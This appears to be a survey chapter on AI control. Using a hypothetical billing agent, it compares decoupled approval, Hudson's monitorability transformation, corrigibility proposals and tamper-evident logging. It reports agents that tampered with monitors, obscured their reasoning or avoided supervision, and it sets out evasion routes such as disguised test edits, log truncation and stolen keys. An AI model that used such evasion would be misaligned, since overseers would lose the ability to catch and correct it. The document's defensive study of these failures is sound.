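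Most of the improvement came from approval and myopia, before any decoupling. The myopic agents tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but didn't seek one out. Uesato and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on the task. Because a coding agent works with tests, it would constantly have chances to tamper, and decoupling would probably matter more.

The tampering detector is the part of the experiment closest to a self-monitor. It was a neural network trained on examples of tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent. The researchers then used it during training to penalise an agent and to end any episode in which it gave tampering a probability above 50%. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the shutdown. The detector therefore failed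 as a penalty, much as the chain-of-thought monitor did in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, or combining it with a method that removes the incentive to tamper.

These were small agents in a simple world, and the approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards. Human supervisors would find it harder to provide this approval, because they would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

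A developer could apply decoupling to a self-monitor by having the billing agent propose two commands, one to run and one for the monitor to score. If the command that ran damaged the monitor, training would not reward that command for the damage. But a misleading comment in the scored command could still raise that command's score, and the proof does not cover that case. Decoupling would therefore protect the monitor's files and settings better than its judgement. The monitor's verdict would also remain part of the reward, so the objections to training on it would still apply.

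### Hudson's monitorability transformation

Hudson starts from a goal the developer already has and changes it so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with the monitor. Hudson calls a goal monitorable if the presence of a monitor does not change the agent's behaviour. A monitorable goal doesn't require the agent to help the monitor. The agent's chain of thought could still be hard to follow, as long as the agent isn't obscuring it because of the monitor.

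The construction begins, oddly, by giving the agent a free way to override its monitor. With each action, the agent also decides whether to use the override, which might veto an alert to a person or rewrite the monitor's report. The developer then estimates how much each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent did override the monitor, and pays the agent that amount whether it does so or not. A small bonus goes to actions that accept monitoring. In symbols, the new reward is

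*R*(*a*, *i*) = *Q*(*a*, overridden) + δ*i*,

where *a* is the action, *i* is 1 if the agent accepts monitoring and 0 if it overrides, δ is the bonus, and *Q* is the expected total reward under the original goal, including later steps. The agent must pursue *R* one step at a time, with no regard for future values of *R*.

Suppose the billing agent can edit a test openly or conceal the edit (the numbers here are again invented). The open edit is worth 10 if the agent overrides the monitor and 4 if it doesn't, because the monitor will then probably stop the run. The concealed edit is worth 9 because concealment takes some effort, and this value is the same with or without an override because the monitor misses the edit. The bonus is 0.5.

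| Action | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open edit, monitor overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Open edit, monitor accepted | 4 | 10.5 |
| Concealed edit, monitor overridden | 9 | 9 |
| Concealed edit, monitor accepted | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent overrides the monitor under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it edits the test openly and lets the monitor report the edit. The override is freely available so that concealment would be a waste of effort, and the bonus gives the agent a reason not to use the override.

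Simpler changes to the original goal don't achieve this. If the developer just removes the override, the open edit is worth 4 to the agent and the concealed edit is worth 9, so the agent conceals it. If the developer also rewards the agent for each flag it accepts, the reward has to exceed 5 to make the open edit the better choice, and by then the agent may gain by provoking flags. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes the same argument about an agent that must cross a square where it may receive a shutdown request. An agent that can't refuse the request has a reason to detour to a button that disables such requests, while one that earns a large reward for accepting has a reason to go back and trigger a request.

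That paper applies the construction to corrigibility, which means accepting corrections and shutdown through approved channels. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Until somebody requests a change, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal. Hudson says a similar proof works for monitoring.

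The timing of the reward also helps remove the incentive to interfere, because the developer gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the agent carries it out. If the action corrupts the reward estimate, the corruption comes too late to change the reward for that action, and a myopic agent doesn't optimize for later rewards.

### How the calculation can fail

In a real system, part of the agent's own network would learn to predict the override values. Any error in the prediction for an action affects the accepted and overridden versions equally, so it gives the agent no incentive to use the override, but it can make concealment look better than openness because those two edits are only 1 point apart.

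Suppose a fraction *x* of the open edits used to train the predictor ended with the monitor stopping the run, and the developer recorded those outcomes as if the agent had overridden the monitor. The predicted value of an open edit then falls to 10 − 6*x*. If more than a sixth of the examples are mislabeled, the value drops below 9 and the agent learns to conceal its edits. Hudson proposes replacing the outcome of each stopped run with an estimate of what would have happened under an override. The agent also has to use the override in some training runs, or the predictor has nothing to learn from.

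Concealment that has no downside for the agent is a problem even when the predictions are perfect. If the concealed edit were worth 10 instead of 9, both edits would score 10.5 with monitoring accepted, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the open one. Hudson acknowledges the equivalent gap for corrections and advises developers to make sure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent worse off. Permissions can do this for a settings file. It is harder to ensure that the agent loses something by leaving a sentence out of its chain of thought, unless it needs that sentence to do the task.

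The agent must also actually be myopic. Suppose an accepted flag ends the run, while an overridden one leaves time for another step worth 10.5, and the agent counts the next step's reward at 90% of its value. Overriding is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 19.45 to the agent, compared with 10.5 for accepting, so the agent overrides. Hudson thinks it is at least as reasonable to assume that networks are myopic by default and need training to acquire longer-term goals. But a company wants its coding agent to complete projects that take hours. The transformation puts the foresight this requires into the value estimates, but training may not keep it there. It is also unclear whether trained models pursue reward at all.

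A monitorable agent could also hand its work to helpers that aren't monitorable, the problem Holtman described as unsolved. Hudson would penalise the creation of such helpers. The original agent could override its helpers' monitors as well as its own, and would receive a bonus for overriding none of them. This leaves open what counts as creating an agent, and Hudson calls the mechanism for vetoes between agents an engineering challenge.

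Even if the transformation works as intended, it does not improve the original goal. The billing agent still edits the test, and the customer is protected only if the monitor recognises the edit and somebody acts on the flag. Hudson hopes that developers could then train out the behaviour the monitor catches, because training would no longer reinforce tricks that sacrifice something else to avoid the monitor. But Hudson calls this part of the argument conceptual and is "far from comfortable" recommending such training without stronger theory and evidence.

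A developer might get similar behaviour more easily by leaving the monitor out of training. Hudson objects that the agent could then learn either to ignore the monitor always or to ignore it only when people do, and no training example would distinguish the two. Hudson doubts that models of roughly human ability will be aware enough of their situation for this to matter. In Hudson's account, the main practical benefit of removing the incentive is that developers could keep learning from the runs a monitor interrupts, which are often the unfamiliar cases where training is most useful.

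### Tests of the transformation

The monitorability transformation had no experimental results when Hudson proposed it in July 2025, but the tests in the corrigibility paper provide some indirect evidence. In the grid world with the shutdown square, an agent that crossed the square with requests enabled received a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions of the world where requests were possible. No other training method reached 10%. Among agents that had no way to refuse, 62.5% in one version and 80% in the other pressed the button that disables the requests.

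Another test had agents collecting fruit in a grid world. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a correction, after which the agent would avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents that couldn't refuse corrections picked an average of 5.2 unsupervised unripe fruits and only 0.3 supervised ones. They had learned to avoid places where the supervisor was watching, which in this setting is equivalent to evading a monitor. Agents with the transformed goal picked supervised fruit as readily as any other and accepted about 98% of the corrections. A large reward for accepting corrections worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but less well where it was scarce.

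The paper's August 2026 version adds a test with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, along with instructions to cheat. Each model was told in the prompt that a monitor would read its reasoning and block its code if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. The models could turn the monitor off by writing one line to a settings file.

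When prompted to pass the tests without getting caught, the agents disabled the monitor 73% of the time and tried to obscure their reasoning in 17% of the cases where they cheated. When they were prompted to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually doing so, those rates fell to 1% and 0.1%. The agents cheated about as often under both prompts, and the monitor caught nearly every case.

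This is weak evidence for the transformation. The second prompt told the models to leave the monitor on and dropped the instruction to avoid getting caught, so they may only have been following instructions. One model, Kimi-K2.5, also made nearly all the attempts to obscure reasoning. Hudson has not yet trained a language model on the transformed reward. In 2025, Hudson proposed doing this on coding tasks where cheating is possible, and comparing how often the model evades its monitor under the transformed and original rewards.

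## The case for making the agent want its monitor

Hudson's transformed agent lets its monitor report an edited test, but the agent would also keep working if the monitor crashed. Supporters of endorsement want an agent that would care about the crash. They start from a design rule of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, set out in *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The rule is that designers should never build an AI that comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend the switch.

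### A search that finds nothing

If the billing agent would do better without its monitor, it may search for ways past the monitor as it plans, and the developers are relying on that search to fail. They can block the routes they have thought of, but the agent may consider a kind of action that none of them imagined. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is cut off from the internet but sends mobile-phone signals by varying how it accesses its memory. Even that example understates the problem, because people were able to think of it.

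Suppose each idea the agent tries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating the monitor, independently of the others (the numbers are invented). After 3,000 ideas, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A better monitor lowers the chance for each idea, but a more capable agent working for longer will have more ideas. Eliminating the risk requires an agent that doesn't look for ways to defeat the monitor.

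On this view, a plan has failed once the agent starts looking for a way past its monitor, even if it never finds one. For example, the model at OpenAI disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. A developer who followed Yudkowsky's rule would not be satisfied with a scanner that recognised the disguise, because the model would still be trying to evade it.

Yudkowsky would still isolate the AI. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but nobody treats the shell as a reason to allow a meltdown. Designers should work as though the barrier did not exist, but still build it. If the AI ever tests the barrier, they should be surprised and find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* treats a lever that cuts all power to the computing centre the same way. The lever might help if everything else fails,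 but the design must not depend on it.

### Tolerating a monitor and wanting one

An agent can accept a safety measure without caring about it. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an agent that doesn't mind when someone presses its off switch. Under a more ambitious design, the agent would notice damage to the switch, tell the programmers, and try to repair the switch if nobody answered.

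Yudkowsky thinks developers should usually aim for tolerance, although the ambitious design sounds safer. An agent that wants a safety measure may act on its own idea of what the measure should do. For example, an AI that wants to stay inside a box might build a superintelligence outside the box to keep itself in. The billing agent might decide that its monitor is too lenient and rewrite it to flag every change to a test, which would overwhelm the reviewer with false alarms.

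Yudkowsky also points out that many safety measures matter only after something has gone wrong. By then, other things may have failed unnoticed, possibly including the agent's understanding of what the monitor is for. Leaving a monitor alone requires less of a faulty agent than improving it would.

He makes an exception for agents that change their own code or build other agents. An indifferent agent may drop its monitor when it rewrites itself, so these agents need at least some desire to keep a safety measure, or the measure will lack reflective stability.

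### What indifference fails to secure

The technical term for much of this is corrigibility, which the previous section used in a narrow sense. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four conditions for it in *Corrigibility*. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other agents.

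The condition on broken safety measures applies directly to self-monitors. If a software update stops the billing agent's monitor from starting, an indifferent agent keeps working without it, but a corrigible one reports the failure. Reporting also addresses most of Yudkowsky's worry about overeager agents, because people then decide how to repair the monitor.

Soares and colleagues examined whether indifference could meet conditions like these, using a simple problem in which an agent acts, someone may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. Let *N*(*a*) be the expected task value of a first action *a* if nobody presses the button. Let *S*(*a*) be the expected score for shutting down properly if somebody does. As in Hudson's shutdown example, too small a reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and too large a reward gives it a reason to cause one.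 A technique called utility indifference, from Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction that makes the two cases equal:

value if pressed = *S*(*a*) + [*N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)] = *N*(*a*).

The agent will no longer give up any task value to change the chance of a press. But *S*(*a*) has cancelled out, so the agent also gives no weight to how well its actions prepare for a shutdown. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop on command would lower the task value from 100 to 99 and raise the shutdown score by 1,000 (these numbers are also invented). The agent compares 99 with 100 and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do this however small the loss of task value and however bad the resulting shutdown. By the same reasoning, a billing agent built this way would start its helper programs without monitors if monitoring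 slowed them down at all.

The correction also gives the agent an incentive to get itself shut down when things go badly, because *N*(*a*) is the value the agent expects *given* that nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10, so the agent builds it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

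Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove this second problem. They consider the agent's neglect of its shutdown features harder to fix, because compensating the agent for a shutdown is central to the technique. Their result covers one way of combining two goals and does not rule out others. Holtman later constructed an agent and proved that it meets their formal conditions within stated limits.

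### The reason to avoid interruption comes back

The main objection to endorsement is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid interruption. A robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. Designers can add a clause to the goal that makes the robot want its off switch, but the reason to avoid interruption then reappears somewhere else. The middle column of this table follows Arbital's account of the off switch, and the last column applies the same steps to the billing agent.

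| Designers' patch | Result for the off switch | Result for the billing agent's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the safety measure to exist | It wants nobody to press the switch | It keeps the monitor but disguises its edits |
| It wants people to be able to use the measure whenever they wish | It wants people not to wish to press the switch | It persuades the reviewer that edited tests don't matter |
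| It wants to stop when told | It builds another agent to fetch the coffee | It starts a helper program that works through the pause |
| It doesn't think about the measure at all | Its best explanation of the world still includes a switch | It notices that runs stop after test edits and infers that something is watching |

In the previous section's example, passing the tests earned 10 points, a flag subtracted 8, and an honest repair succeeded half the time. Suppose the developers apply the first patch by adding 9 points for having a working monitor at the end of the run. Deleting the monitor and editing a test is still worth 10 points, while an honest repair is now worth 5 + 9 = 14, an open edit 2 + 9 = 11, and a disguised edit 10 + 9 = 19. The bonus protects the monitor from deletion, and an agent that couldn't disguise an edit would choose the honest repair. But every plan that keeps the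 monitor gets the same 9 points, so the bonus can't make an honest repair more attractive than a disguised edit.

Penalties for deception run into a similar problem. An agent that would gain by misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal would solve the problem. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

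*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) objects that if an AI accepts constraints because it genuinely values accepting them, it is already aligned, and the proposal only restates the problem.

### Ranking safety above the task

One reply is to stop the task from competing with safety. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates the safety terms from the reward for performance and ranks them higher. It proves that the safety terms still dominate when the agent only approximates them. For the billing agent, a term for telling the reviewer the truth could outrank all 10 points for passing the tests, so an honest repair would rank above a disguised edit.

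This is better than the flat bonus because the honest and disguised plans now receive different scores. But the developers still have to define telling the truth, and the agent may find a misleading statement that satisfies their definition. Armstrong, who helped write the 2015 paper, argues more broadly in *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what people value. For instance, the billing agent may have to choose which facts to mention to a busy reviewer, and a rule against lying doesn't settle that.

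Hudson's transformation avoids the sequence differently, by basing the reward on what the agent would earn if it had overridden its monitor. Such a transformation produces what Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a narrow kind of vulnerability to correction, which he distinguishes from corrigibility as a whole. An agent can accept every correction it receives and still do nothing to help people discover what needs correcting.

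### An agent that helps to correct itself

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the objection applies mainly to agents with long-term goals of their own. He proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including those about correction. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because that is what the overseer wants. It doesn't need a full theory of human values to predict this, and Christiano expects more capable agents to be better at predicting what the overseer wants.

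His argument also allows for mistakes in training. In a passage that *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes, Christiano says that even an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it will help with its own correction and build successors that share those preferences more closely. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep leads back to the path. If the billing agent is slightly wrong about which edits count as cheating, it still has a reason to point out the doubtful ones to a reviewer.

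Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, shares the hope that almost-corrigible agents will help to improve themselves, but doubts that an agent whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences will do so. Suppose such an agent gives happiness more weight than people want. If it reported the flaw, people would correct it, and the correction would make the future worse by the agent's mistaken standard, so the agent has a reason not to report it.

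Harms would therefore make corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would want its principal, the person or group in charge, to be able to guide and correct it, and it would take on other work only because the principal asked. If the billing agent cares about passing tests only because the company wants them to pass, it loses nothing it values when the company pauses it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes this goal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build chatbots and agents on.

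Mixing corrigibility with other goals could undermine this, because each of the other goals gives the agent something to protect. But an agent without other goals has no ethics of its own to stop it from following a harmful order. Harms calls corrigible AI extremely vulnerable to misuse and would want only wise representatives to control a superintelligent version. He also worries that corrigibility may be "anti-natural". An agent that learns to get things done will generally also learn to protect itself from interference, and it could come to resist interference by its principal too. Harms doesn't know whether this effect is stronger than the tendency of nearly corrigible agents to become more corrigible.

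The case for the proposal has weakened somewhat since 2024. Harms has added a note saying that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically", and he now sees a critical flaw in the comparison with a basin that draws agents in. He still thinks much of the work is valuable. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks, training runs or papers.

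### A ship tested on a lake

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that an almost-corrigible agent may try to help, but doubts that it will know what to fix. A company would face a similar problem if it had to promise that a new kind of cargo ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but could test it only on a lake. The tests would reveal leaks and poor handling, and the builders would fix them. Most of the remaining work would be predicting how a storm differs from a lake, which requires a theory of waves and materials.

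An AI developer also starts under easy conditions, when the agent has little control and hasn't thought much about its own motives. After the agent has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself, it may find it no longer endorses some of its earlier habits. Similarly, a person guided by an imagined mentor may learn the mentor's blind spots, and then do things the mentor would disapprove of but never notice. An agent that hasn't reached that point can't report the problem, however honest it is, so on this account its help is least useful for the most important failures.

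AI developers also know less than shipbuilders about why a repair works. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may change the underlying motive or only teach the agent to pass the tests. The agent's endorsement of its monitor is therefore vulnerable to the same training pressure as the monitor's verdict. If developers reward the billing agent for saying that it values oversight, it may say so more often without valuing oversight any more.

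According to the post, testing and repair do improve the odds somewhat, but the gains will probably run out quickly. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, similarly doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. Neither argument requires the agent to be hostile from the start, and both are compatible with the more modest aim of making today's agents easier to correct while developers can still test them.

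An agent might also come to support oversight through its own reasoning. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* suggests a capable agent might conclude that it governs better when people trust it and institutions remain legitimate, but leaves open whether this differs from ordinary alignment. If the agent supports oversight only for this reason, its support may end when it no longer needs people's trust.

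### What developers ask of their models

Practical methods are less ambitious than Harms's single goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists training models to accept shutdown and correction, having them defer to people when they are uncertain, and restricting their abilities in ways that protect oversight. The survey also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. According to the survey, nobody yet knows how to build an agent that accepts legitimate correction but keeps ethical limits against misuse.

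Developers can write a model specification, a document that describes how they want a model to act and why. The specification used in the experiments in *SIGMA* (2026) states that training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without its knowledge, so people need to be able to notice and correct such errors before they spread. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed" but could not express this in mathematics, whereas the specification explains it to the model in English.

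It asks the model to value people's ability to understand and correct it, and says a good person in the model's position would respect this kind of oversight. But it also makes the rule against undermining oversight a hard constraint, which applies even if the model is confident in its reasoning and the rule seems to conflict with its other values. The developers hope the model will obey the rule even if the explanation fails to persuade it. Harms warns against this mixture of goals because the model's other values could give it a reason to resist. However, those values may also lead it to refuse a harmful order, which Harms's agent would carry out.

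*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a more detailed list of seven behaviours that names Anthropic's Claude. The model should not hide from legitimate monitoring, influence its own training without permission, secretly withhold effort, or help other AIs or copies of Claude do any of this. It should also prefer cautious options to drastic action on its own initiative, which guards against the overeager agent that Yudkowsky described.

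A model that never touched its monitor or thought about it could satisfy nearly all seven items, so most of the list calls only for tolerance. The exception is that Claude should report unsafe behaviour by other AIs or other copies of itself, but only if someone asks. None of the items calls for the model to report when its own monitor has stopped working.

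## The case for making interference evident: logs, tripwires and missing signals

If the billing agent's monitor stops and the agent has no instruction to report this, somebody outside the agent has to notice. Supporters of the sixth proposal assume that some interference with the monitor will succeed, and they try to make sure it can't stay hidden.

The idea comes from computer security. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) wanted to stop an attacker who takes over a machine from secretly changing log entries written before the takeover. In the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, they observe that many security systems detect fraud afterwards, supply evidence, and rely on the courts to deter the next attempt, rather than preventing fraud directly.

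An AI agent doesn't face legal punishment, so evidence of interference helps only if people act on it, for example by pausing the agent or restoring a file. The evidence may also come too late. A company can restore an edited test the next morning, but it may never recover money the agent sent to a stranger.

### Building the log

A hash function turns any text into a short number. Changing one character of the text changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same number. To chain a log, the machine computes a hash for each entry *e*ₙ from the entry itself and the hash before it:

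*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

If someone changes entry 40, hash 40 no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An intruder can get around this by changing entry 40 and recomputing every hash from there on, because the hash function is public. The machine therefore adds to each hash a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a log of this kind for AI agents in 500 trials of altered, deleted, reordered or forged entries, and the log's check detected the tampering every time. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, and an agent that took over the machine might find it there.

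Schneier and Kelsey solve this by changing the key after every entry. The machine tags entry *n* with key *k*ₙ, computes

*k*ₙ₊₁ = H(*k*ₙ),

and erases *k*ₙ. Anyone who has the current key can compute the next one, but recovering the previous key would mean reversing the hash function. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check the log.

Suppose the billing agent takes over the machine just before the machine writes entry 100. The agent finds *k*₁₀₀ and no earlier key. It can't alter entries 1 to 99 unnoticed, because it can't compute valid tags for the altered versions. From entry 100 on, it can write anything with valid tags.

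The company can use this to preserve evidence of the takeover. If the machine logs each command and replaces the key before running the command, then the command that gave the agent control is entry 99, which the agent can no longer rewrite. The machine has to complete both steps first because an attacker who takes control before it replaces the key can falsify the latest entry.

### Sending the latest hash outside

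The agent can still delete entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents that design genomes, points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A log whose last entries were deleted therefore looks the same as one that never had them. The remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals to a place the agent can't reach.

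Suppose the billing machine writes one entry per second and sends out its latest hash every 60 seconds, most recently after entry 60. The agent takes over at entry 100 and deletes entries 61 to 99. The remaining log still matches the hash held outside, so the check doesn't reveal that 39 seconds of activity are missing. If the agent had taken over just before the next hash was due, it could have removed nearly 60 seconds of entries. If it deleted entry 60 or any earlier entry, the log would no longer match the hash.

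The agent can't fill the gap with invented entries either, because it doesn't have *k*₆₁. The log has to end at entry 60, as if the machine had crashed. If the keys hadn't changed, the agent could have replaced the real entries with 39 innocent ones and continued as normal.

Publishing a log's hashes more often limits how much activity an agent can erase from it, but costs more. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a log for AI agents that publishes its hashes on a public blockchain (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). They estimate that publishing every 10 events would cost about $23 per 100,000 events. Publishing every 1,000 events would cost about 23 cents, but at one event per second, the agent could then erase up to 17 minutes of its activity.

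They also tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. It also missed every case in which someone kept two internally consistent versions of the log. Comparing the versions with the published hashes exposed all of these cases.

Outside copies are useful only if somebody compares them with the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume from the start that the machine keeping the log can't be trusted. If that machine can predict that nobody will check an entry, it can change the entry without being caught, so they conclude that a log needs frequent audits to be tamper-evident at all.

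Audits must use few resources if they are to be frequent. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash summarises the two below it and the top one summarises the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the machine supplies only the hashes needed to compute the top hash from that entry. For a log of 80 million entries, the proof is 3 KB, while a plain chain might require 800 MB. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses trees of this kind (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). *NovaFabric* (2026) uses a similar tree for records of AI agents' runs.

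Schneier and Kelsey concede that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their method, because it can send each log entry there as it writes it. A coding agent's machine often has such a connection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps the log on a separate machine and gives the agent no keys. Outside hashes are still useful there, because whoever runs the log machine could rewrite the entire log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an outsider who relies on a company's own log still has to trust the company.

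### Events that never reach the log

A chain protects entries only after the machine has written them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing and chaining cannot make up for a missing entry. Applied to the billing agent, the proof compares one history in which the agent makes two permitted edits and logs both with another in which it also edits a test and does not log that edit. The logs, their hashes and any outside copies of the hashes are identical in both histories. An auditor who sees only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and can never safely conclude that the agent followed the rules.

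Proving that the agent broke the rules is easier than proving that it kept them. One reliable record of a forbidden edit proves a violation, even if the rest of the log is missing. To show that the agent kept the rules, the company needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would include any forbidden edit. For the billing agent, this could be a list of file changes kept by the operating system.

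In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then made one agent's control software falsify its own log while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. A separate process had recorded everything sent between the software and the model, and comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications.

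Logs can also lose entries without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects any model reply that contains more than one tool call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. The logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had a second record.

Careful reading misses many altered logs. When Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs, one of their best language-model readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In a later test, the researchers compared the two records using rules they had fixed before any run took place. They found 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

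Another of their experiments closely resembles the billing example. The control software changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the transcript of the model's messages contained the same false result as the log. But the researchers had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A company that worries about edited tests should therefore keep a record of the test runs as well as the agent's transcript.

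These results are for tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers planted the falsifications themselves. They also kept the second record where the control software couldn't write to it. An agent that could write to both records could make them agree.

### A false verdict in a faithful log

A complete log can still mislead people if the monitor was wrong. If the billing agent passes off an edited test as routine maintenance, the log will contain a clean verdict with a valid hash and tag. Checking the chain confirms that the monitor gave this verdict, but not that the verdict was correct.

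The company can still have a better monitor judge the same run later, as long as the log includes what the first monitor read. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's chain of thought out of their log, partly because some providers may forbid customers to record it. A later monitor would have to judge the edit without that chain of thought, which in Baker and colleagues' experiment exposed many cheats that the actions alone did not.

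### Signals whose absence is the alarm

A heartbeat distinguishes a monitor that has stopped from one that has found nothing to flag. The monitor sends a short signal to an outside machine at fixed intervals, and that machine raises an alarm if a signal doesn't arrive. Sending the latest hash at regular intervals can also serve as a heartbeat. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could delay publishing hashes, and that someone outside has to check that they arrive on time.

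If the signal were always the same word, the agent could stop the monitor and send the word itself. To make this harder, the outside machine can send a new random number each time and require the monitor to return it with a valid tag made with its current key. An agent that has taken that key can still answer correctly, so a heartbeat works best when the monitor runs under an account the agent can't enter. The agent may then still be able to crash the monitor, but it can't impersonate it.

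Networks also lose signals. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor sends one signal per minute and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost. An alarm for every missing signal would go off about 14 times a day. If the outside machine waits for three missing signals in a row, false alarms fall to about one every two years, because the chance of losing any given three is one in a million. But the agent could then run without a monitor for up to three minutes before anybody knows.

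To close that gap, the company can have the outside machine approve the agent's commands only while the monitor's heartbeats arrive. Stopping the monitor would then also stop the agent's work, which removes much of the reason to do it. However, every lost signal would also delay legitimate work, so the company would need a more reliable network than a simple alarm requires.

### Planting violations to test the monitor

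A monitor can keep sending a heartbeat after it has stopped detecting violations. An update may have broken it, or the agent's behaviour may have drifted from the examples the monitor was trained on. The company can check by mixing made-up runs that contain known violations in with real ones, and counting how many of the made-up runs the monitor flags.

Suppose the billing agent's monitor normally catches 95% of edits that loosen a test, and a fault has reduced this to 50%. The company plants ten such edits. A working monitor will flag at least nine of them about 91% of the time, but the faulty one will do so only about 1% of the time. Ten planted edits are therefore enough to reveal a fault this large.

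The result applies only to violations like the planted ones. In the worked example on training against flags, the monitor caught 95% of plain violations and 10% of disguised ones. If the company planted only plain violations, the monitor would do well on the test and still miss most disguised ones.

Realistic violations are hard to make. Dai and colleagues required that a strong language model, shown an original log and its altered copy, do no better than chance at picking out the altered one. They had to repair their alteration program five times before it met this standard. They also gave a language model their checking rules and asked it to add false sentences that the check would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with new text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log. The researchers then changed one line of the check so that each genuine sentence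 could count only once, and the model failed in all 50 attempts.

A simpler test can show whether a check ever flags anything. Dai and colleagues compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the outside record of a different run, and the check flagged every one. The check had raised no false alarms on correctly matched logs, and this test shows that wasn't because it never flags anything.

Zhao proposes testing the auditors in a similar way. The testers would plant violations, keep a complete reference record, then remove some entries from the log and sign it again. An auditor should sometimes answer that the evidence is insufficient, and the test would count those answers too. Zhao hasn't run the test yet.

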